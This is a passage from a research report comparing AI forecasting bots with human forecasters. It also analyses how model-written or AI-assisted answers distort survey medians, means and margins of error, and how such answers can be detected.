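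Individual rankings favoured people more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, but in summer only four did. These rankings use total points, so a bot ranks lower if it misses questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points in spring, a higher average than six of the professionals had, but finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average could also be partly luck, since the interval around it extended about 12 points either side.

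The systems that did best were built for forecasting, unlike ordinary chatbots. Most entrants add software to a language model to search for news, run several forecasts and combine them. Metaculus also runs simpler bots, which give different models the same short prompt with a summary of recent news. The best of these came first in early 2025 but only eighteenth in spring 2026, behind more elaborate systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

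Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher setting. In Kauk's study, by contrast, reasoning effort hardly changed the models' estimates of extinction risk. Models seem to make use of extra reasoning when a question comes with news and a past record to work from, and the extinction prompt included neither.

### The Metaculus Cup

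In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 20 August, a bot was first in the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer contest at 15%.

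Luck matters a lot in the Cup because each season has only about fifty questions. Two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, which suggests that skill matters too.

Metaculus's simpler bots did less well. The one it highlights from the spring Cup, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, most of whom answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is slightly below the middle.

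### ForecastBench and the visible market price

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is an ongoing test that also uses only questions about the future. A program generates half of the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Manifold.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several systems was no longer statistically significant. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median when only market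 questions were counted.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The bots have been answering newer questions since then. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. Metaculus's professionals also ended up nearly level with the bots, even though they could discuss their forecasts.

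A more serious problem is that a model could get a respectable score on ForecastBench by copying market prices, with no forecasting ability of its own. The benchmark's market questions come with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with public code, estimates how much the price is worth. ForecastBench runs its own simple models both with and without it. Converted from the benchmark's index to the Brier scale, the typical results on market questions were as follows:

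| Forecast | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Model without the price | 0.235 |
| Model with the price | 0.102 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 0.085 |

These models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price helped a lot, but copying it exactly would have been more accurate still. The figures are medians over about 30 runs, so the best current models may do better.

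Kauk's models answered the extinction question under conditions closer to the second row, with no web search and no market price. It is unclear how much search would have helped. Metaculus's review cites a live test in which removing search made AIA Forecaster's Brier score 3.6 times worse. But in the spring tournament, a DeepSeek model without research did not do clearly worse than the same model with a news service.

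Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, and 442 were significantly less accurate than that price. This is a demanding standard, because the price was ten days newer than the one supplied with the questions. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard were no better than a copy of the older price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median looked better than the newer price, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. With so many entries, two would probably look that good by luck, but luck is a less convincing explanation here because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

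A good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, so a forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions that gives more direct evidence that an AI system drew on the market. The system was about as accurate as the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Such a forecast is useful to someone who has not seen the market, but it adds nothing to what the market shows.

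### Short-term and conditional questions

Almost all of these results concern events a few weeks or months away. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved between January and May 2026. Many of ForecastBench's market questions were also nearly settled, with half of the prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions resolved by early 2026 were mostly short-term and had plenty of data, while longer-range questions were still open. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction risk.

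Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI accident would be if governments required licences for large models. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

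These questions are hard to score because only one course of events actually happens. The institute is therefore also testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and replay from that point many times to see what difference the change makes.

### Questions about AI

Nobody has published enough data to show whether bots forecast AI better or worse than other subjects. Metaculus lists AI among 17 subject categories in its spring tournament but gives neither the number of AI questions nor separate scores for them. If the 99 shared questions had been spread evenly across the categories, about six would have been on AI. Scores typically differ by 18 points per question, so the interval around an average over six questions would extend about 19 points either way, and even a lead as large as the professionals had in 2025 would be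 barely detectable.

Some questions about AI are not about its abilities. Examples from Metaculus include whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. Answering these correctly depends on knowledge of finance, law and politics, so it is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts AI's abilities.

People have a clearer record on AI progress, and they have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

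*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a specialist's own forecast from January 2026. Cotra's median prediction was that, by the end of the year, the best AI would complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours at the time. By early March, the estimate for a new model was already 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that her forecast was probably much too low.

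In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. By July, AI systems had roughly matched the superforecasters' score but had not clearly beaten it.

While some forecasts were too slow, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

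Lists of surprises can also make forecasts look less accurate overall than they are. A question about whether AI will do something by 2030 can resolve before then only if AI does it. Questions on which progress is slow stay open, so forecasts on them do not yet count as mistakes. The grading of *AI 2027* is less prone to this problem because it compares progress with predictions for a fixed date.

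The evidence on whether bots share the human error is very thin. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, that year. AI did solve one, which gives a 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.90. A single miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Several misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but weaker than the same number of independent misses, since one mistake about the overall pace of AI could cause them all.

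Bots may be too cautious in forecasts about AI. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice suits a typical tournament (67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved as "no"), but it is worse for a field where the best model can be out of date within months. A model's training text also predates its forecast, so the model may underestimate what current AI can do unless it searches for recent results.

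Metaculus could test this with its existing data by scoring the AI questions separately and checking whether the bots tend to err in one direction. It would probably need to combine several seasons to have enough questions.

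## What model answers do to a median, a mean and a margin of error

Model answers can distort a survey of researchers, even though teams of bots now forecast about as accurately as professionals. A forecast that combines a hundred models also contains far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. The size of both effects can be calculated.

### The mean and the spread

Let e be the contamination share, the fraction of answers in a supposedly human dataset that came from models. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the human answers, and m and s for those of the model answers. The mean of the mixed dataset is

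mean = (1 − e)μ + em

and its variance is

variance = (1 − e)σ² + es² + e(1 − e)(μ − m)²

The first two terms average the spread within each group. The third adds the spread from the distance between the groups' means.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model had written one in five answers to the general extinction question in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers' answers have a mean μ of 16.2% and a standard deviation σ of 23.0 points, and those from Kauk's models have a mean m of 10.2% and a standard deviation s of 4.6 points. The mixed mean would be 0.8 × 16.2 + 0.2 × 10.2, or 15.0%. The variance would be 0.8 × 529 + 0.2 × 21.2 + 0.16 × 36, or about 433, so the standard deviation would be 20.8 points.

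Neither change would attract attention. The mean falls by only 1.2 points because the two groups' means were six points apart, and the spread stays wide because the remaining researchers include some who answered 0% and some who answered 70%.

### The median

The median depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it. If F(x) is the share of human answers at or below x, and G(x) is the same for model answers, the mixed median is the x at which

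(1 − e)F(x) + eG(x) = 0.5

If every model answer lies above the median, G(x) is zero and F(x) equals 0.5/(1 − e). With e at 20%, F(x) is 0.625, so the median moves up to the researchers' 62.5th percentile. If every model answer lies below the median, the median moves down to their 37.5th percentile.

Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the researchers who answered the general question gave a probability of 10% or more. The other 53% gave less, so the 62.5th percentile is at least 10%. The median would therefore rise from 5% to at least 10%, while the mean would fall.

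That result assumes that nearly all model answers lie above the new median, which is not true of Kauk's. Their median is 10.0%, so about half of them are 10% or lower. If they follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation above, the mixed median is roughly 9%. If more of them are exactly 10%, it reaches 10%.

The median moves so far because very few researchers answered between 5% and 10%. At least half gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, which leaves at most 3% in between. Adding about 80 answers of 10% to the 1,321 real ones would raise the median from 5% to 10%, and the added answers would make up less than 6% of the total. Generating them would cost about a dollar at the prices Kauk paid. Outsiders could not easily submit them, but invited authors could produce the same effect by letting a chatbot answer the survey for them.

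The same gap helps explain why the version about losing control of AI had twice the median of the general version. The shares who answered 10% or more differed much less, at 51% for the version about losing control and 47% for the general one.

Analysts often prefer the median because it resists extreme answers. Adding eighty answers of 100% would raise the survey's mean from 16.2% to about 21%, while the median would rise only to 10%, the same as if all eighty answers were 10%. But model answers are rarely extreme, and the median does not protect against many ordinary answers on one side. Polls of close elections are vulnerable in a similar way. The political scientist Sean Westwood estimated that 10 to 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate led in polls before the 2024 American election.

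The table extends the example to other contamination shares. The last column gives the highest percentile of the researchers' answers that the median can reach.

| Share of model answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 50th percentile |
| 5% | 15.9% | 22.5 points | 53rd percentile |
| 10% | 15.6% | 21.9 points | 56th percentile |
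| 20% | 15.0% | 20.8 points | 62.5th percentile |
| 40% | 13.8% | 18.3 points | 83rd percentile |

Once models supply more than half of the answers, they can put the median anywhere.

On a forecasting site that gives recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does in its community prediction, e is a share of the total weight, not of the accounts. For example, a site might count forecasts from 20 bots that update every day and keep full weight, and from 80 people whose older forecasts have faded to a quarter of full weight. The bots would be a fifth of the forecasters but would have half of the weight.

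AI-assisted respondents change the numbers differently. If every researcher moved a fifth of the way from their own answer towards a chatbot's 10.2%, the mean would again be 15.0%, but the median would be only 6%, and the standard deviation would fall further, to 18.4 points. To correct the published median, an analyst would therefore need to know how people used the models, not just that the models had "20% influence".

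### The margin of error

The usual 95% margin of error for a mean is 1.96 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of answers. It is 1.2 percentage points for the 1,321 researchers and 1.1 for a mixed dataset of the same size. The mixed dataset's interval, 13.9% to 16.1%, is therefore slightly narrower, and it just excludes the researchers' own mean of 16.2%.

A larger survey would make this worse. With four times as many answers and the same share written by models, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.6 points, but the mean would still be 1.2 points too low.

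The formula also assumes that every answer is independent. In the illustration, 264 of the 1,321 answers come from models. If all 264 people used the same popular chatbot, a fifth of the dataset would depend on which chatbot that was. Kauk's models typically differed from their overall mean by 4.6 points. An analyst who did not know which chatbot people had used would need to widen the margin of error from 1.1 points to about 2 to account for this. Recruiting more people would not remove the extra uncertainty, because they would consult the same chatbot.

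The sampling error of a median is easiest to express in percentiles. With 1,321 answers, the 95% interval runs from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile. The upper end is right where the answers jump from 5% to 10%, so even with no contamination from model answers, a slightly different sample of researchers might have produced a median of 10% instead of 5%.

### Why many models are not many opinions

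Averaging improves forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel, though errors in the same direction remain. The error correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly forecasters' errors are related. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

Take n forecasts whose errors each have variance σ², with correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their average adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by n²:

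variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of k independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the n correlated ones are worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish described this adjustment in 1965. With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, k is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding forecasts would barely increase k, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for panels of models that judge which of two answers is better.

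| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

An analyst who ignores the correlation divides the standard deviation by the square root of 100 instead of the square root of 2. This makes the margin of error about seven times too small, so a published margin of 1 point should be about 7 points.

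Whether this correction applies depends on what the number is for. If the aim is to learn what AI researchers believe, 1,321 randomly chosen researchers are 1,321 separate draws, even if they all make the same mistake about the future. If the aim is to estimate the risk, the shared mistake matters, and the survey's margin of 1.2 points does not include it. The same distinction applies to Kauk's models, whose mean is 10.2%, plus or minus 0.6 points, by the usual formula. That range is a fair description of models on sale in November 2026 (if one ignores that many come from the same developers), but it does not measure how far the true risk might be from 10%.

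### How strongly models' errors correlate

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three older models on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula, three models with that mean correlation count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models with the same correlation. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

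This measure exaggerates how far the models make the same mistakes. If two people working separately correctly give each of a series of events a 70% chance, both will be 0.3 too low when an event happens and 0.7 too high when it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 comes from this kind of shared luck, and the figures for people may come from different sorts of questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is firmer evidence of a common mistake. Averaging the three would leave most of that error in place.

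When a question asks for a fixed quantity, luck does not affect the correct answer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the remainder. For a typical model, the average error accounted for 91% of the variance.

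Thirty answers from one model were so highly correlated that they were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models were less correlated, at 0.59, but thirty answers with that correlation would still be worth only 1.7 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the model's errors on each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the typical error by 74% to 79%.

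Averaging repeated answers from one model evens out the small differences between them, but it doesn't remove an error the model makes every time, just as averaging thirty readings from a badly adjusted set of scales still gives the wrong weight. Newer and larger models may do better than these on rough estimates, but averaging Kauk's five runs per model would still leave any such error.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified about 1,000 items, and their votes together carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

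Conventional forecasting models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined American forecasts of COVID-19 and found a cluster of 14 models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86. Kish's formula gives those 14 models an effective sample size of little more than one.

### How many bots make a good team

A few good bots do better together than one, but large teams do worse. Metaculus tested this with its spring 2026 tournament by building teams of increasing size, starting from the top of its bot ranking. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, too close together to say which size was best. Accuracy declined beyond ten bots, and teams of 30, 50, 100 and all 173 were clearly worse.

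Correlated errors cannot explain the decline alone, because adding bots as good as the first ten would bring little benefit but do no harm. In this test, each new bot ranked below those already in the team, and a median gives the weakest bot the same weight as the strongest. Some developers choose models for the independence of their errors as well as their skill. According to Metaculus, the highest-placed open-source bot, which finished eleventh, included Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

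In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a diverse team of models systematically. They had 25 models work through 350 unrelated problems, grouped the models by how similar their written reasoning was, and picked the most typical model from each of three groups. These three then voted on two sets of 100 forecasting questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended.

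On one question set, the trio was right 81% of the time, compared with 80% for a vote of all 25 models. On the other, which awards partial credit, the trio scored 0.302 and the full group scored 0.296. These leads are tiny, and about one in eight randomly chosen trios did as well, so the results give little support to the method for choosing the three. A different way of grouping the models produced a trio that won on the first set and lost on the second. Choosing the most dissimilar models within each group did not help either, and the resulting team did worse than over 90% of random teams of the same size on the partial-credit questions.

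The more reliable result is that three models did about as well as 25, at roughly a fifth of the cost. This is close to what Kish's formula predicts if the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, since three forecasts are then equivalent to 1.4 independent ones and 25 are equivalent to 1.6.

### Weighting a crowd of models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold and did not let them search the web. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the mean of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. Both were worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. An analyst can also combine forecasts by giving models different weights.

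Douven then used 160 earlier questions to fit a logistic regression that gave each model a weight. The combined forecast scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, better than any single model. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so the combined forecast went down when those models' probabilities went up. Models tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, when their errors were less like the others', and their own accuracy made almost no difference.

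Douven concludes that crowds of models can be wise if the method of combining them exploits their different errors. The evidence for this is modest, because a score of 0.241 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Some of the improvement may also come from keeping forecasts close to 50%. A much simpler formula, based only on the difference between two models' probabilities, scored 0.243, and it cannot give a forecast below 27% or above 73%. Forecasts near 50% cannot score much worse than 0.25, so a formula that produces them will beat a group of overconfident models even if it contains little information.

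Fitting weights also requires resolved questions, so nobody can fit them on human extinction. Weights that work for elections or product launches may be wrong for extinction.

### Letting models discuss their forecasts

Models can also revise their forecasts after reading one another's reasons. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The models worked in groups of three, and each first made its own forecast. Each then received all three forecasts with their reasons and could change its own. The group's forecast was the median of the three final forecasts.

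Discussion reduced error by about 4% in groups that combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave all three the same information. Error was measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The improvement was similar when each model received different information, but it could have been due to chance. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve and may have got slightly worse. The 4% result is fragile because its p-value was 0.017 and Schneider and Schramm ran four such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

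The pattern makes sense if discussion helps only when group members make different errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a more extreme version on their Fermi questions, where three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. The models did at least as well when asked to revise their answers without seeing any others.

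Discussion can therefore make a margin of error misleading. If an analyst calculates the margin from the spread of final answers, a 93% drop in disagreement makes the result look about fourteen times as precise, even though accuracy has barely improved. This supports Lorenz and Fritz's advice to use the first-round spread to judge a simulated Delphi panel's uncertainty.

### People who consult a model

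When people consult the same model, each person's forecast may improve while the group's improves less or gets worse. Suppose 100 forecasters have errors that are typically 10 points, with a correlation of 0.1. The error of their average is typically about 3.3 points. If an assistant cuts each person's error by a quarter, to 7.5 points, but raises the correlation to 0.5 because everyone gets similar advice, the error of the average rises to 5.3 points. With individual errors of 7.5 points, the average is less accurate than it was without the assistant whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.19.

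Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found accuracy gains of 24% to 28% in an experiment with 991 people. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the exchange rate of the rouble. One group used an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group used the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore how often things usually happen. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the study does not compare assisted people with people working alone.

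Both assistants improved individual forecasts, even the one designed to give bad advice. Their effect on the groups' medians was less clear. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), a longer account of the trial, reports that the standardised error of the median forecasts was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the bad one.

That result came from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have given something like the price of a bitcoin, which was far too low, and the bad assistant happened to push people towards much larger numbers. The table excludes that question.

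| Group | Typical individual's error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Bad assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People with the bad assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, yet their median forecast was almost twice as far off as the control group's. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, since they all received advice with the same faults. But the comparison covers only five questions, and the researchers dropped a sixth after seeing the data. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the trial does not consistently show a loss of diversity or harm to the group forecast. There was no sign of harm with the good assistant.

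Spiro looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community prediction moved towards the forecasts that language models gave later, but it also moved towards the correct answers, and Spiro found no clear influence from models after adjusting for that.

This is weak reassurance because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used the first community prediction recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and few forecasters can have relied on it. People who now consult much better models every day may be influenced more.

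### Markets

Traders' influence on a prediction market's price depends on how much they bet, so one bot with a large balance can move the price a long way, while two hundred bots with small balances may hardly affect it.

A standard simplified model shows why. Suppose that each trader bets so as to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader with wealth w, who believes the probability is p when the price is q, will want to hold

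w(p − q) / (q(1 − q))

shares, where a negative number means betting against the event. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so these holdings must add up to zero. That happens when q equals the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose 800 people with $100 each believe an event has a 30% chance, and 200 bots with $10 each believe it has a 10% chance. Counting every account equally gives an average of 26%. The bots hold only 2.4% of the money, though, so the market price is 29.5%. If a single bot with $80,000 replaced all 200, it would hold half of the money and the price would be 20%.

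Distorting a market therefore costs more than distorting a survey. The bot with $80,000 has to risk its money, and it can expect to lose if the other traders are right. When questions resolve, money also passes from less accurate traders to more accurate ones, which gives the more accurate traders greater influence over later prices. A survey counts each respondent once, regardless of past accuracy.

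Markets have done better than groups of models. Douven compared the average of the 15 models with Manifold's price on the date the newest model's training data ended, so that the market had no advantage from later news. The market's Brier score was 0.132 and the models' was 0.266. Better models with access to search might close much of that gap.

This protection weakens when a market is small or a question takes decades to resolve. A modest bet can move the price if few people are trading, and bad forecasters keep their money until the question is settled. The protection also depends on traders disagreeing. If most of the money belongs to people and bots that rely on the same few models, the price will reflect those models' shared error, and few traders will see any reason to bet against it.

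## Detecting model-written answers and estimating how common they are

To correct a survey's median for model-written answers, an analyst would need to know what share of the answers came from models and how the models answered. Published estimates of that share in paid online surveys range from under 1% to more than 80%, largely because the studies counted different things.

### Bots and invited people

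Undisclosed model answers can come from bots posing as people or from real people who consult a chatbot. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) note that it is much easier to have a bot complete one survey from a link than to have it keep an account with a survey company and answer repeatedly without attracting attention.

Bots are a minor worry for surveys that invite known experts, such as AI Impacts' survey and LEAP's expert panel. The main concern there is that experts will use AI to help them answer. Bots matter more for LEAP's sample of the American public and for forecasting sites that anyone can join.

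### Evidence from the text

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six text classifiers, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. They used written answers to three surveys, all old enough that people must have written the original answers. They then had language models produce competing answers by writing from the question alone, polishing a person's own answer, or completing the whole survey in the manner of a particular respondent.

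The test scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen model answer as more likely to be model-written than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on answers written from the question alone, and between 0.64 and 0.74 on polished answers. When a model imitated one respondent throughout, the best detectors averaged only 0.61.

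Classifiers can do much better when researchers train them on the specific question being asked. Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, trained one for each of three open-ended questions in a German survey about same-sex partnerships. The classifiers caught 97% to 100% of the answers that Google's Gemini had written. However, the training examples came from the same model and prompts as the test examples, while a real respondent could use any chatbot and prompt.

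Wang and colleagues also looked at each respondent's answers together. People skip optional questions and mix one-word replies with long ones, while the models answered more questions and wrote answers of more even length. A simple score based on these habits, calibrated on only five respondents known to be human, raised the average AUROC to 0.75 for models imitating a respondent. The score needs several written answers from each person, and it performed worse when the team removed half of the text questions.

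LEAP would suit this approach because panelists explain every forecast in writing and take part for months. The XPT's rationales predate ChatGPT, so they could serve as the human examples, although the score was less accurate when its examples came from a different survey.

### Evidence from questions, behaviour and identity

Some survey questions are included only to catch fake respondents. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a test by the survey company Prolific, where he works. The company recruited 125 people with good records and ran each of five AI agents (bots that use a language model to operate a web browser) 25 times. Ordinary attention checks, which tell the respondent to tick a certain box, caught 32% of the agents' surveys and wrongly flagged 14% of the people.

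*How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (Martherus, Podkul and colleagues, 2025) tested questions that a language model can answer but most people can't, such as a request for a short program in the old computer language Fortran. OpenAI's Operator agent answered two of the three questions correctly every time, but the study had no human comparison group. In Gordon's test, questions of this type caught 47% of the agents' surveys and wrongly flagged 31% of the people. Such questions would probably work even less well in a survey of AI researchers, many of whom can program.

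Questions designed to detect model-written answers can work better. *A scale for detecting LLM-generated responses in online survey research* reports that a set of 22 such items correctly classified 98.8% of 1,800 simulated respondents and 95.8% of 1,518 people. A four-item version was nearly as accurate.

Even good trap questions are of limited use against AI-assisted respondents, who may consult a chatbot for one hard question and answer the rest themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of this in a survey about drones and privacy. Only 67% of the people they suspected of using a language model passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Three leading chatbots all passed the check, so the suspected users probably answered it themselves, and carelessly.

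A survey page can also record typing, pasting, mouse movements and switches to other windows. Xu and Malkin relied mainly on pasting. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in longer passages from elsewhere, people who pasted something into every open-ended question, and people who admitted using a model. The suspected users took as long as the others or longer, so fast completion was not a useful sign. Pasting is weaker evidence among experts, who may well draft a long rationale in a word processor.

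Identity checks and account histories show that a respondent exists, has one account and has behaved consistently over time. These checks can exclude many respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* reports several ways of screening a sample of 11,114 American adults. Of these, 9,151 passed trap questions, but only 3,977 matched a record in a voter file. Many of the unmatched people may have been real, since not every adult is registered to vote. Expert panels already have better evidence of identity than these checks provide, but that evidence does not reveal whether a panelist used a chatbot.

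Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared nine kinds of agent with 3,242 people on a survey about AI. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or numerical ratings did.

### A probability on its own

Respondents answer the central question in a survey of AI risk with a number, which gives almost no indication of whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose, for illustration, that models wrote 50 of 1,000 answers to the extinction question, and that 40% of model answers and 15% of human answers are exactly 10%. Then 20 model answers and about 143 human answers are 10%. An answer of 10% has about a 12% chance of being a model's, and an analyst who deleted all such answers would remove about seven human answers for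 every model answer.

Panelists' written reasons are of limited help in detecting estimates that came from a model. A panelist can take a probability from a chatbot and explain it in her own words, or form her own estimate and have a chatbot write the explanation. A perfect text classifier would flag only the second answer, although only the first puts a model's estimate into the aggregate. Xu and Malkin point out that researchers who receive a suspicious answer can't tell whether a model supplied the opinion or just corrected the grammar.

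Organisers can instead look for changes in the whole distribution of answers. The AI Impacts survey's median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023. This is weak evidence against heavy contamination after ChatGPT's release, because a chatbot that repeated the published 2022 figure would also have left the median unchanged.

### How many flagged answers are false alarms

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if model answers are rare. With e again as the contamination share, let h be the proportion of model answers that a check catches and f the proportion of human answers that it wrongly flags. Then

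share of flagged answers that are model-written = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's check for AI agents caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But 124 surveys are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. Even at that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms.

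If models wrote 10 of 1,000 answers, a check that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2.4% of the other 990 will produce about 24 false alarms. Only 10 of the 34 flagged answers, or about 30%, will be model-written. The table repeats the calculation for other checks, using the error rates from the tests described above.

| Check | Model answers caught | People wrongly flagged | Flagged answers that are model-written, if 1% of all answers are | The same, if 10% are |
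|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check, at the highest plausible false-alarm rate | 100% | 2.4% | 30% | 82% |
| The 22 purpose-built items | 98.8% | 4.2% | 19% | 72% |
| Mouse tracking (Gordon) | 94% | 4% | 19% | 72% |
| reCAPTCHA, an automatic risk score (Gordon) | 96% | 7% | 12% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues' respondent score | 27.7% | 5% | 5% | 38% |
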